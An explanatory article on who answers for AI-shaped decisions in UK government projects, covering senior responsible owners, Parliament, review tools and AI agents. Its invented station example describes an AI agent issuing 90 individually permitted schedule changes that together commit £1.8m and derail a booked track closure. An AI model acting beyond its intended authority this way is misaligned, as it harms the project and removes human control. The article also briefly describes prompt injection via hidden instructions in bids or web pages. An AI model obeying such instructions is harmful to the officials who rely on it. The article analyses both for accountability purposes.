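# Human accountability for AI-driven decisions in government projects

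## How accountability works in a government project, and what AI changes

Human accountability for AI-driven decisions in government projects concerns who must explain and justify a project decision that an artificial intelligence (AI) system made or shaped. A government project is a temporary piece of work with a budget and a purpose, such as building a railway line, a prison or a new tax computer system. Departments use AI to forecast cost and delay, sort through review findings and draft documents, and some have begun to consider software that acts without waiting for a person. Governments already had rules about which official answers for a failing project, but they wrote those rules for human decisions, so the rules can be hard to apply when AI is involved.

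*Data Analytics and AI in Government Project Delivery* (2024), commonly called the Belfast Paper, gives the usual UK statement of the difficulty. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, then the government's centre of expertise in project delivery, wrote it with the Central Digital and Data Office, another government unit, and two professional bodies, the Association for Project Management and the Major Projects Association. Data scientists at No. 10 Downing Street also contributed, and part of the content comes from a summit in Belfast in June 2023.

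The four bodies spend most of the paper arguing for more use of AI. They begin their discussion of risk with ordinary mistakes by project staff, who may misunderstand a result, base it on poor data or apply the wrong model. Because many people cannot see how an AI application reaches its output, the four bodies also expect some staff to accept the output without question and others to reject it without examining it.

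They then name two properties of AI as longer-term risks, using terms from the UK government's 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Adaptiveness is a system's ability, acquired in training, to draw inferences its makers did not foresee. Autonomy is a system's ability to decide or act without a person's express intent or continuing control. When a system acts this way, they write, "it is unclear who is accountable".

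The four bodies judged that adaptiveness and autonomy posed "fewer immediate risks for project delivery" in the short term, given the uses they expected and the technology's current maturity. That was reasonable in March 2024. The Belfast Paper's examples are models that predict how a project will go, software that sorts the recommendations in a review, and large language models (systems that generate text) that draft a generic risk register for the team to rework. In each case, the output goes to a person before it affects the project. The judgement holds only while that remains true. The four bodies promised to monitor the matter closely, but named no date or event that would prompt them to reconsider it.

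### Accountability, responsibility, liability and blame

Whether it is unclear who is accountable depends on what "accountable" means. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition in a 2007 article, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He describes a relation in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If a department publishes its project data but nobody can question the department about it, the department is transparent but not yet accountable under this definition. In what follows, accountability means the duty of a person or body to explain and justify a decision to a forum that can question them and impose consequences.

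The UK government's definition is close to this but leaves out the consequences that Bovens includes. Government Project Delivery, the central function for the project profession, sets it out in its guide to the role of the senior responsible owner (SRO), the named official who answers for whether a project meets its objectives. An accountable person must justify their actions or decisions to a person or body with greater authority, which has formally assigned the accountability. Only one person can be accountable for a given matter (two officials in a formal job share count as one), and that person cannot delegate or share the accountability.

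Responsibility, liability and blame are different. Suppose a department is building a laboratory, and an engineer at the design firm checks the ventilation drawings but misses an error. The builders then have to replace the ducts at a cost of £2 million.

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. The engineer was responsible for the check, perhaps together with a design manager, since people can share responsibility and delegate it. Liability is the legal duty to pay for a loss or put it right. The contract may place it on the design firm or leave part of it with the department. Accountability rests with the SRO, who must explain to those above why the project lost the money and what checks were in place. Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and deserves criticism for it. The engineer may deserve blame for skipping a step, or nobody may deserve it if a competent checker would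 have missed the same error. The SRO must explain the loss whether or not anyone is to blame, even if the design firm pays for all of it.

A contract clause that makes a software supplier pay for an AI system's errors settles only liability. *Managing Public Money*, HM Treasury's rulebook for anyone who handles public funds in central government, warns more generally that an organisation cannot transfer every risk along with the work, least of all reputational risk, and so should keep oversight of whoever acts for it.

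### From the project director to Parliament

Government Project Delivery issued its current SRO guide in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The chain of accountability it describes begins with the project director, a full-time manager who makes all the day-to-day decisions about planning the work, monitoring suppliers, controlling changes and reporting progress. The project director answers to the SRO, who normally appoints them.

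The SRO owns the business case, the document that justifies the project by its costs, benefits and risks. The SRO also chairs the project board and should consider stopping the project if the reason for it no longer exists. The department should not give the role to a contractor. An SRO stays accountable for their decisions after the project ends, which will matter when a fault in a forecast takes years to show. A sponsoring body may sit between the SRO and the top of the department. This is a senior person or board that gives direction and takes decisions above the SRO's authority.

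A department's accounting officer answers to Parliament for its use of public money. This is usually the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. HM Treasury requires the accounting officer to test significant plans against four standards. Regularity means that the spending has legal and parliamentary authority. Propriety means that it meets the standards of public conduct. Value for money is judged by comparing the plan with the alternatives, including doing nothing. Feasibility means that the department can carry out the plan accurately and on time.

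If a proposal fails one of these and cannot be changed to meet it, but the minister still wants to proceed, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction and obey it. The accounting officer must also send the papers to the Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that examines public spending. The department normally publishes the exchange. A direction records that the minister made a decision the accounting officer could not defend, but it cannot make an unlawful act lawful.

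The minister in turn answers to Parliament for the department's policies and actions. Civil servants ordinarily speak to Parliament on a minister's behalf, not their own. Accounting officers are an exception because they answer in person for public money. SROs of major projects are another, and the rules for them changed recently. Government Project Delivery's *Appointing senior responsible owners in government* (2026), a policy note in force since 1 April 2026, sorts SROs into three tiers.

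| Tier | Which projects | Who appoints the SRO | Appointment letter | To whom the SRO answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Major Projects Portfolio | Government priorities costing over £1 billion across their whole life and likely to gain from central support; includes "mega projects" of over £10 billion | Accounting officer and Government Head of Project Delivery, jointly | Compulsory and public | Accounting officer, ministers and, personally, Parliament |
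| Departmental major projects | Projects outside the Portfolio that need Treasury approval | Accounting officer | Public, if issued from 1 April 2026 | Accounting officer, ministers and, personally, Parliament |
| Other projects | Projects that need no Treasury approval | The department | Optional | A senior level within the department |

The cost thresholds come from HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* (2026), which also allows the Treasury to add a project to the Portfolio in exceptional circumstances.

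The middle tier is large. NISTA's *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities* records that the Portfolio shrank on that same day from over 200 projects to just over 80. (NISTA, the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, oversees major projects and succeeded the Infrastructure and Projects Authority.) Ministers decided to keep the more than one hundred affected SROs directly answerable to Parliament. Government Project Delivery's *GPD-PN 04/26* (2026) confirms that SROs of departmental major projects remain personally accountable and that departments must publish their letters. However, departments now manage assurance, the independent checking of a project's health, for projects outside the Portfolio. A middle-tier project that relies on an AI forecast therefore has a named person who answers to Parliament, but probably fewer reviewers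 from outside the department who might ask where the forecast came from.

The appointment letter is the most useful single document for finding out who answers for a project. Under the Government Project Delivery guide, it should state the line of accountability, the date accountability starts, the expected tenure, and the SRO's decision powers and their limits. The SRO signs the letter and can raise concerns with the accounting officer first.

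### What Parliament can ask, and what the auditors examine

Select committees are the cross-party groups of members through which Parliament questions government. The Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), known as the Osmotherly Rules, guides officials who appear before them. Since the 2014 revision, a committee can directly ask the SRO of a major project to account for the project's implementation and delivery, and for their own decisions and actions in delivering it. The SRO may also disclose that a minister or official intervened during implementation in a way that affected cost or timing, and what advice the SRO gave about the change.

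Policy development lies outside this line of accountability, and questions about the merits of a policy go to the minister. Under the Cabinet Office guidance, select committees are not disciplinary tribunals. If questions are likely to focus on the personal conduct of a named official, the minister may offer to appear instead or send a senior official, and any disciplinary inquiry takes place inside the department. The government set these limits, and a committee can try to press beyond them. Parliament has never endorsed the rules, as the Institute for Government's *The updated guidance on the Osmotherly Rules* points out.

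The National Audit Office, which audits central government on Parliament's behalf, supplies much of the evidence. Its value-for-money studies examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department used its resources. The National Audit Act 1983 bars it from questioning the merits of policy objectives. According to HM Treasury, most hearings of the Public Accounts Committee concern these studies, and the auditors try to agree the text with the accounting officer beforehand so that the committee does not spend time disputing facts. The government replies formally to each recommendation, generally about two months after the committee's report, and reports twice a year on its progress with those it accepted. The officials concerned mostly face public criticism and later checks on whether they have done what was promised.

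Much of this is specific to the UK. The United States has no SRO and no accounting officer. Congressional committees question agency heads and other officials, the Government Accountability Office audits programmes for Congress, and agency inspectors general report to both Congress and the agency's head. The Program Management Improvement Accountability Act of 2016 requires large agencies to name a senior official responsible for the quality of programme management across the agency, but that official does not answer for one particular project as an SRO does. The US also has no published letter that makes one official answerable to the legislature for one project, and no written direction that passes a contested decision to a minister. Government Project Delivery describes even the project director as a specifically UK government role. Both countries have audits and questioning by legislators,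 and both expect someone present to be able to give reasons.

### What the chain takes for granted

A committee might ask an SRO why the project signed its main contract six months late. That question makes sense only if a person made the decision, knew the grounds for it and could have decided otherwise. The HM Treasury test for an accounting officer, which is whether they could justify the proposed activity if asked to defend it, rests on the same assumptions.

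A person can be accountable simply because of the post they hold. An accounting officer must take responsibility before the Public Accounts Committee even for business they delegated and for events before their appointment. This formally answers the worry in the Belfast Paper, at least for a system that works inside a project, because the SRO is accountable for it as for everything else on the project. But the SRO may struggle to explain a decision that an AI system produced. An accounting officer who inherits a bad decision made by people can read the file or ask them for their reasons, and the committee can recall a predecessor. If an AI system produced the decision, the file may contain the output but no reason for it, which leaves the accountable person with little to tell the committee.

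Adaptiveness weakens the assumption that the person who made a decision knew the grounds for it. For example, a forecasting model trained on the records of past projects might predict a nine-month overrun, and the SRO might postpone the contract as a result. The SRO made that decision and could have ignored the forecast. But if the model found its pattern in ways its makers did not foresee, neither the SRO nor the supplier may be able to explain why it predicted nine months rather than three.

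SROs need not understand everything themselves, and they have always relied on reasoning they could not reproduce. Few of them could check a structural engineer's calculations, for example. But the engineer can come to the meeting, state the assumptions, and say what would change the result. With a trained model, the SRO may have only its past accuracy to go on. This is useful evidence that the tool tends to be right, and it may be enough for a forecast, but it does not give a reason for the particular figure.

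HM Treasury guidance already helps with part of this. It says each "business critical" model should have its own SRO, senior and experienced enough to understand the model in context. Results should be treated with some scepticism, normally presented as a range, and not given more weight because they look precise. Departments should publish a list of these models at least once a year. A project that relies on a forecasting model may therefore have two SROs, one for the project and one for the model, and anyone tracing a decision needs to know which one they are talking to. The rule is limited because each department sets its own threshold for what counts as business critical. The guidance also treats a model as the product of its input data and founding assumptions, which suits a spreadsheet better than a system whose working assumptions came from training and were never written down.

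Autonomy weakens the assumption that a person made the decision and could have decided otherwise. For example, a purchasing system might reorder steel overnight, within a spending limit, because it forecasts a price rise. Nobody chose that order, and the money is committed before anyone sees it. The Osmotherly Rules allow an SRO to tell a committee that a minister or an official changed the project, but they have no equivalent provision for a change that software made.

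Accountability for what the purchasing system does can be traced to whoever decided to install it, gave it access to the budget and set the limit. That person had reasons for the decision and alternatives to it. Organisations already work this way. No SRO approves every invoice, and a committee that finds a bad one asks about the controls. This approach is largely right, and any workable scheme will rely on it. Whether it is fair to the named person is a separate question, because nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

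Delegating to an AI system differs from delegating to a person in two ways. First, when a senior responsible owner (SRO) delegates to a person, that person is responsible for the task and can give an account of it. The official definitions of "accountable" and "responsible" both refer to persons, so when software takes over a task, someone must be named as responsible for it. Second, an SRO needs some idea of what a system will do in order to set sensible limits on it, and adaptiveness makes this harder to know. A system with autonomy but little adaptiveness, such as one that reorders steel whenever stock falls below a fixed level, poses little difficulty because it follows a rule that anyone can read. A highly adaptive system whose forecasts a person weighs before acting is harder, but a person still chooses whether to act on them. The difficulty is greatest when a system is both autonomous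 and highly adaptive, because the SRO is then accountable for limits set on behaviour that nobody predicted.

Government Project Delivery's list of what an SRO's appointment letter should cover includes the SRO's own decision powers and their limits, but does not yet include decisions that software makes or shapes within the project. An SRO who signs the letter has to find out about those decisions for themselves.

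## Finding where AI makes or shapes project decisions

A list of the software a project has bought will miss much of the AI used on it. According to the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), suppliers now routinely build AI into mainstream software as a background function, and users do not always notice it. Office packages such as Microsoft 365 include AI tools by default, so a project officer can use AI to summarise a contractor's progress report even if nobody on the project decided to introduce it. Contractors and consultants also bring their own software.

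It works better to start from the decisions. The advice in APM's *AI is already in your programme but is your governance keeping up?* is to find every point where an AI system influences a decision or action, however small, and then to work out who is responsible if the output is wrong. (APM is the Association for Project Management.) This is sound, but APM does not go into how to conduct the search. A project office could do it in five steps:

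1. List the decisions the project has to make at each stage, whether or not anyone thinks AI plays a part in them.
2. For each decision, collect the papers and figures that reached the person who made it, and ask the author of each one how they produced it. Put the same question to contractors and consultants.
3. Where an AI system contributed, write down what went into it, what came out, and what it left out or placed low on a list.
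4. Ask what happens to the output if no person responds to it.
5. Check the access rights. Any AI system whose account can change the schedule, place an order or send an instruction belongs on the list, even if staff describe it as an adviser.

The table gives a starting set of decisions, from the business case to closure.

| Stage | Decisions to list | Where AI may come in |
|---|---|---|
| Business case | Whether to proceed, with which option, budget and end date | Forecasts of cost and duration; summaries of evidence; drafted text |
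| Procurement | Which bidders qualify and who wins | Comparison of bids with requirements; drafted scoring notes; forecasts of delay under each bid |
| Delivery | The order of work, which changes to accept, what to buy and when | Schedule forecasts; software that edits the schedule; agents |
| Reporting and assurance | Which problems to escalate, what reviewers investigate, whether the project passes a review | Early warnings; document analysis; drafted reports |
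| Closure | Whether to accept the work, whether the benefits arrived, which lessons to record | Summaries of test results and past reports |

Closure is easy to forget, but the records a project leaves behind may train the model that forecasts the next one.

Departments may already hold records that help with the last of the five steps. The *AI Management Essentials tool*, a self-assessment on the UK government's website, includes a question on whether organisations keep a complete and current record of the AI systems they develop and use. The Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard requires central government bodies to publish details of algorithmic tools used in decision-making. Both records cover systems rather than individual decisions, so departments can use them to check a list of decisions but not to replace it.

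### Four levels of influence

The question in the fourth step, about what happens if no person responds, helps to sort each entry into one of four levels.

| Level | What the system does | If no person responds |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Supplies a fact, forecast or summary | Nothing changes |
| Recommends | Proposes a particular course of action | Nothing changes |
| Acts unless stopped | Gives notice of an action and waits for a set time | The action takes effect when the time runs out |
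| Acts alone | Carries out the action | The action has already taken effect |

The first two have documented uses in UK government projects. The Early Warning System, which NISTA (2026) announced in its annual report on major projects, informs by flagging major projects at risk of moving to a red rating. Assure Assist, a document-reading tool also from NISTA, recommends by proposing questions for project reviewers.

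No government project is publicly known to use a system that acts unless stopped, or one that acts alone, though some may exist unreported. The nearest cases are outside project delivery. For example, ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs has put AI agents into its virtual contact centre, and that their supplier, Salesforce, says they will route cases automatically.

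The level describes a tool's part in a particular decision, so the same tool can have a different level in another decision. Assure Assist recommends what reviewers should ask, but it only informs the later decision on whether the project should proceed, because the reviewers' report comes between the two. That decision can still depend heavily on the review. NISTA explains in its assurance toolkit that the Treasury often requires one before it approves a project.

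### How forecasts, document tools and bid tools steer a decision

A machine-learning forecast extends patterns from past projects to a new one. Construction Management reported on the use of such forecasting in the Transpennine Route Upgrade, a programme to improve the railway between York, Leeds, Huddersfield and Manchester. The forecasting company nPlan gathers a customer's past schedules and models how that customer carries out projects using deep learning, a technique that finds patterns through many layers of calculation. According to nPlan's *AI FOR CAPITAL PROJECT DELIVERY*, the company can also draw on a much larger archive of more than 780,000 past schedules.

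The rail programme intended to use these forecasts in place of quantitative schedule risk analysis. In that older method, planners typically estimate a range of durations for each activity, and a computer simulates the whole schedule many times. A machine-learning forecast may well be more accurate, since planners tend to be optimistic. But if the archive holds few projects like the one at hand, the forecast may be wrong without any visible sign of the error. The Belfast Paper, by the Infrastructure and Projects Authority and its partners, says that such predictions rely on high-quality, representative data about past projects.

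The Early Warning System has a different weakness: its warnings about projects NISTA is not actively monitoring depend on data from the departments that run them. NISTA says the tool has already proved helpful, particularly for these projects, but gives no accuracy figure. The tool predicts a rating, which is a judgement of a project's prospects. SROs supply that rating themselves each quarter, unless NISTA has supported or independently reviewed the project in the previous six months. If a department's data is too optimistic, the tool may not flag the project, and NISTA may send its experts elsewhere.

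Language models influence decisions through what they retrieve and what they draft. Many government tools that read documents work roughly the way the Public Sector Fraud Authority says its fraud risk tool does. The software splits each document into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To answer a question, it retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and the language model writes its answer from those. A passage that the search misses cannot affect the answer, however important it is. For example, a warning about unstable ground in an appendix on drainage might never reach a summary of construction risks.

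When AI drafts a document, the draft tends to determine what the team discusses. A team that receives a draft risk register with 30 entries will probably spend its meeting on those 30, and a risk missing from the draft will come up only if someone thinks of it unprompted.

Tools that compare bids are newer. Google launched a preview of one in October 2026, as part of a product for US government agencies. According to MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026), Google says the tool can compare proposals with the stated requirements and federal purchasing rules, identify gaps in qualifications, evaluate bids against standard criteria and write documents to support the contracting decision. The US health department and the state of Missouri are early users of the wider product, but it is unclear whether either uses it on bids. Forecasts can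 also inform the choice between bids. nPlan advertises a case in which a government assurance agency, unnamed in the company's summary, tested four highway tenders for their chances of finishing on time and the cost of delay before choosing between them.

Evaluators may spend less time reading a bid that the software has marked as incomplete than they spend on the others. Using the software to draft the justification for the award is more troubling for accountability. If it also compares the bids, the file may contain fluent reasons that no evaluator had, and an SRO who later has to explain the award would be relying on them.

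### What a ranking leaves at the bottom

A tool can change a decision through the order in which it presents true information, even though staff often describe such a tool as harmless because it "only informs". The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, has published a description of one such tool, its *Priority Screening Algorithm*, which ranks scientific papers for people reviewing the evidence on a question. It learns from each paper they accept or reject and moves the remaining papers most likely to be accepted to the top of the list. This saves a great deal of reading, but if the reviewers stop before the end of the list, the ranking determines which papers they don't read.

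Assure Assist, which NISTA used to call Scout, does something similar for project reviews. A review team may receive up to 150 documents and spend days on them, according to NISTA's *Scout*. In the tool's published code, the Cabinet Office's *IPA scout*, the software takes in the project's documents and a set of review criteria, and a language model assesses the project against the criteria. Reviewers then explore the results in an app to look for possible problems. A directory entry, the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Scout (GOV.UK)* (2025), describes one module that checks documents against the official review guidelines and another that looks for patterns across documents. The tool presents "the most relevant and certain points first", to avoid swamping the reviewers, and links each finding to the page it came from.

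The links help guard against invented findings because a reviewer can open the page and check, but they don't help with issues the tool missed. Putting the most certain points first can also place important ones lower in the list. It is much easier to be certain that a project has no signed benefits plan than that its passenger forecast is too high, though the forecast could matter far more to whether the project should go ahead.

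### What the 92.5 per cent figure leaves out

Government Project Delivery reported that by June 2025 Assure Assist had completed beta testing with real users and had shown 92.5 per cent accuracy in identifying appropriate lines of enquiry. In another account, from mid-2025, it said the tool was over 90 per cent accurate in "mimicking human judgement" and halved review teams' preparation time. Neither account gives the number or type of projects in the test, who decided which lines of enquiry were appropriate, or what kind of mistakes made up the remaining 7.5 per cent.

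The kind of mistake a tool makes matters most. The College of Policing (2025) separates two measures in its guidance on testing AI. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that the tool finds. Suppose a tool suggests 40 lines of enquiry and experts agree that 37 are appropriate. Its precision is 92.5 per cent, and the three false alarms waste a little time. But if the documents contained 50 issues worth pursuing, the tool has missed 13 of them. Another tool might find 37 of 40 real issues, which is a recall of 92.5 per cent, but mix them with 60 false alarms.

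Simple accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, can be a worse measure than either. If a project has real problems with only three of 40 criteria, a tool that never reports a problem is right about the other 37, which is again 92.5 per cent. Nobody suggests that Assure Assist works like this, but the published figure alone is not enough to distinguish it from a tool that does.

Recall deserves more attention than precision in a project review, because an experienced reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in minutes, while a missed issue may go unnoticed until it costs money.

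The test has a further limit if it compared the tool with human reviewers, as the phrase about mimicking human judgement suggests. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), which helped to build the tool, defines quality in *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) as the accuracy of a tool's outputs compared with a person doing the same task. It also acknowledges the drawback that no tool can score better than a human if the human answer counts as 100 per cent. A tool that found a problem the reviewers had overlooked would lose marks for it. An SRO can therefore use an agreement score to judge how closely the tool follows normal reviewing practice, including what reviewers tend to miss.

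The tool's status in 2026 is a little uncertain. Government Project Delivery describes it as stable and ready to support reviews of projects in the Government Major Projects Portfolio, and says it won money from a government efficiency fund for further development. But a NISTA web page archived in July 2026 still described it as being in a "testing phase", though the page may be out of date. Government Project Delivery does not say how many reviews have used the tool, so it is unclear whether review teams use it routinely. The programme that produced it, which also identified more than 20 AI pilots, is closing, and its work is passing into ordinary business. Any team about to adopt the tool should first evaluate its performance, as the Cabinet Office advised when it released the early code, and could start by asking NISTA for the recall figure.

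### Why findings about chatbots do not carry over to agents

The four levels describe what happens to a system's output but reveal little about how the system works. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort systems into five classes by technology because they think classifications by role in a decision are too coarse for studying government. A system that "suggests" something might produce one risk score or several paragraphs of text, which raise different problems.

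Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote, as in the earlier example of reordering steel at a fixed stock level. Glass-box systems, such as a simple statistical formula for the cost of a kilometre of road, learn their rules from data, but an expert can still inspect those rules. Black-box systems, such as a deep-learning schedule forecast, learn rules that even experts cannot usefully inspect. General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots and Assure Assist, are trained broadly, often by an outside company, and can do many tasks. Agentic systems usually add tools to a general-purpose system so that it can pursue a goal and change things around it over a series of steps.

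The distinction between general-purpose and agentic systems matters most for accountability. A person can review each chatbot answer before anyone acts on it, but an agent has already done much by the time there is a result to review, so someone has to monitor it while it runs. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that findings about accountability for chatbots do not transfer to agents that act across several systems without a check at each step.

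One of their examples, New York City's MyCity chatbot, helps show the difference between AI that gives advice and AI that acts. The chatbot wrongly told business owners that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. An owner still had to act on that advice, and some would have known it was wrong. An AI agent that made the same error and had access to the payroll could have made the deductions itself.

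Research on AI in government has barely begun to address agentic systems. A review of 91 widely cited papers on AI in public administration, published between 2019 and 2025, found none that studied an agentic system. Only 11 clearly studied general-purpose systems, and 50 gave too little detail to identify the system. The sample favours older papers, because citations take time to build up, so it may have missed recent studies of agents. The argument that evidence about other AI systems may not transfer to agents is based on how the systems work, and none of these papers tests it on agents. It is still convincing for evidence about people checking outputs one at a time. It does not apply to the known faults of language models, because an agent that contains a language model inherits them, including the tendency to produce explanations that do not reflect the real basis of an output.

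An upgrade from a chatbot to an agent needs a new entry on the project's list of decisions, even if the supplier and product name stay the same. A trial in which staff caught most of the chatbot's errors is weak evidence that they would catch the agent's.

### How far agents have reached into government

An agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, so an early choice, such as which of two versions of a schedule to open, can affect every later step. The person who asked for the work may see only the final document.

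One of the largest rollouts is in Japan, where the Digital Agency began introducing an agent service for about 180,000 officials in October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (2026). A more powerful version, due around December, can work through tens to hundreds of steps in succession, including handling files, running commands and fetching information from websites. These figures come from the agency and describe what the product can do, but not how many hours an agent runs or how often it finishes correctly. Rystrøm and colleagues find that no existing test accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks.

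Small error rates add up over such long runs. If an agent got each step right 99 times in 100, and its errors were independent and never corrected, it would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so this estimate is pessimistic, but it shows why good performance on short tasks is weak evidence of good performance on long ones.

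The Japanese service also opens project decisions to outside influence in two ways that a project office could easily overlook. Officials can write "skills", which are packages of working procedures, criteria and exceptions for an agent to follow, and share them with other ministries. A project that downloads one may apply another ministry's criteria without noticing. Agents that read outside material are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or in a document such as a bid or supplier's report. According to Mynavi News, the agency's standard for the service warns users about prompt injection and requires people to check outputs and make the judgements themselves. Japan is still treating 2026 as a trial year, and not every official with access is using agents.

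Other governments have also started using AI agents. The United Arab Emirates launched its first government agents in May 2026, including one to support procurement teams, and aims to deliver half of all government services through agents within two years, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). In a survey of US federal technology executives, 53 per cent said they were exploring or piloting agents, and 15 per cent said they had already implemented them. ExecutiveGov notes that ServiceNow, a software company, sponsored the survey. "Exploring" could also mean very little. The US tax authority uses agents in several offices, and their supplier says the agents will not pay out money or make final decisions.

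The UK has been slower, at least in public. In January 2026 DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced plans for an assistant for jobseekers, to be piloted later in the year as part of a wider plan to use agents in national services. The National Audit Office's table of government AI uses has no separate category for agents. It lists Claude Code under coding assistants, although Japan's Digital Agency compares its own more powerful agent service to Claude Code. An SRO who searched a department's records for the word "agent" could therefore miss a tool like this.

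None of this shows an agent running a government project. A survey of New Zealand's public service found that project management was a common area for AI use and that agentic AI was a common technology, according to Digital.govt.nz. These were separate rankings, so they do not establish that anyone there uses agents to manage projects. Such software is on sale, however. nPlan offers a product that builds and edits a schedule from a project's documents. Whether the edits take effect before a planner approves them would depend on how the project set it up.

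### The station example

In the station example, which is invented, a department is rebuilding a busy rail station in a £900m programme and uses an AI agent to keep the schedule up to date. The agent reads site reports and delivery dates and proposes 120 schedule changes a week, such as moving a crane or a work crew by a day. It issues the 40 that each cost under £25,000 without a planner's approval, and contractors act on them. It only recommends the other 80, which a planner accepts or rejects.

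The programme has booked a track closure, a period when trains stop running so that builders can work on the line. Over three weeks the agent issues 120 changes by itself, 90 of which affect work that has to finish before the closure. Those 90 changes cost £20,000 each on average. Each one makes sense on its own, because it fills an idle day or avoids a clash between two crews. Together they delay the preparations so much that the closure cannot go ahead on its booked dates, and they commit £1.8m that nobody intended to spend.

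That sum is 72 times the limit, which applied to each change separately. It is only 0.2 per cent of the programme's budget, so it might not stand out in a monthly cost report. The planner dealt with 240 proposals in those three weeks and saw none of the 90.

A list of software would have given the agent one line, probably describing it as an aid to the planner. A list of decisions would have included whether to move a booked closure, and a check of access rights would have shown that the agent could reschedule the work the closure depended on. The agent's log contains 90 small changes, each within its limit, but no decision to move the closure.

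## Whether a named person can fairly be held responsible

After the station programme misses its booked closure, the SRO has to explain why, because they accepted that duty on appointment. It is harder to say whether the SRO or anyone else deserves blame. Whoever assigns the roles needs to consider this beforehand. People have good reason to refuse a post where they will be blamed for things they could not have prevented, and a department that blames the wrong person may leave the actual fault uncorrected.

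By "responsibility", philosophers discussing this question usually mean deserving blame, not having a duty to carry out a task. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) summarises the two conditions that the traditional view sets. The person must have had control, meaning that they could decide freely and had other courses of action open to them. They must also have known the particular facts surrounding what they did. Lacking control or knowledge does not excuse people who brought that lack on themselves. For example, a driver who never had her brakes checked is not excused by not knowing that they were worn.

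### Control and knowledge in the station example

Suppose that, in the example, the supplier suggested the £25,000 limit, and the project director approved it and gave the agent access to the schedule. The SRO agreed to the purchase after reading a short paper that described the agent as an aid to the planner. The supplier's engineers knew that the agent assessed each change separately and kept no running total of cost or delay.

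The planner never saw the 90 changes and had no control over them. Access to the agent's log would change this only if someone had assigned the planner to read it and allowed time for that, on top of the 16 other proposals that arrived every working day. The planner could still deserve blame for something narrower, such as telling nobody after noticing that the preparations were slipping.

The project director had plenty of control. Capping the weekly total, or locking the work that had to finish before the closure, would probably have prevented the failure. The director did not know about the 90 changes, but could have calculated the total that the limit allowed. Forty changes a week at up to £25,000 each come to almost £1m, or nearly £3m over three weeks, and the £1.8m was well within that. The effect on the closure was harder to foresee, because the director would have had to ask how the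 agent treated fixed dates. A competent director would ask that about any scheduler, human or not, so failing to ask looks blameworthy. If the director did ask and the supplier gave a misleading answer, most of the blame moves to the supplier.

The SRO could have refused the purchase or attached conditions, but the paper gave little reason to do so. Whether the SRO deserves blame depends on whether a careful SRO would have asked what happens when nobody responds to the agent's output. That is probably fair to expect now that agents that act by themselves are on sale.

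The supplier controlled the design and knew its weakness, though its engineers may never have heard of the closure. The supplier deserves blame if it did not disclose the weakness. But it employs many people, and the engineer who knew about the weakness may never have spoken to the salesperson who suggested the limit.

All these answers depend on what people asked, what they told each other and what they had time to read, so the same inquiry would work for a failure that didn't involve AI.

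### Matthias's argument for a gap

Matthias claims that for some machines an inquiry of this kind will find nobody. His argument has five premises:

1. It is unjust to blame people for events they could not sufficiently control, and control requires knowledge of the relevant facts.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has that control because the manual sets out what the machine will do. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is to blame.
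3. Some machines change the rules they act on while they are in use, so the manufacturer cannot predict their behaviour and no manual can set it out.
4. Often nobody can supervise such a machine as it works. It may have information that the operator lacks, or be too fast, or handle too many variables, or the supervision may cost too much.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

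He concludes that nobody can justly blame the operator or the manufacturer for a growing class of harms. One of his examples is an office tower's lift system, which learns from passenger traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great financial cost. The system can only adapt by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. The manufacturer could not have predicted this one, and the operator did nothing except switch the lifts on.

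Only the third premise depends on learning. The fourth would also hold for a hand-coded system that ran a nuclear plant faster than anyone could follow. Matthias also has in mind something stronger than the adaptiveness a system acquires in training, since his clearest cases go on learning after delivery. If the station agent's underlying model stays fixed between updates, as is common with commercial language models, the supplier can test the exact version the programme will use, including on a schedule with a fixed closure date. The third premise is then weaker, but it still partly holds, because what the agent does on a given day depends on the site reports it reads and on its own earlier changes, and no test covers every combination of those.

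### The older problem of many hands

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when no machines are involved. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) describes the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejects the two usual solutions, which are to hold the person at the top of the hierarchy responsible or to spread responsibility over the whole organisation. He would instead ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly, and then examine their excuses.

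The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisit the four barriers to accountability she described. One is many hands. Another is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, which lets developers dismiss their errors. A third is blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and the fourth is that software firms own their products without accepting liability for them.

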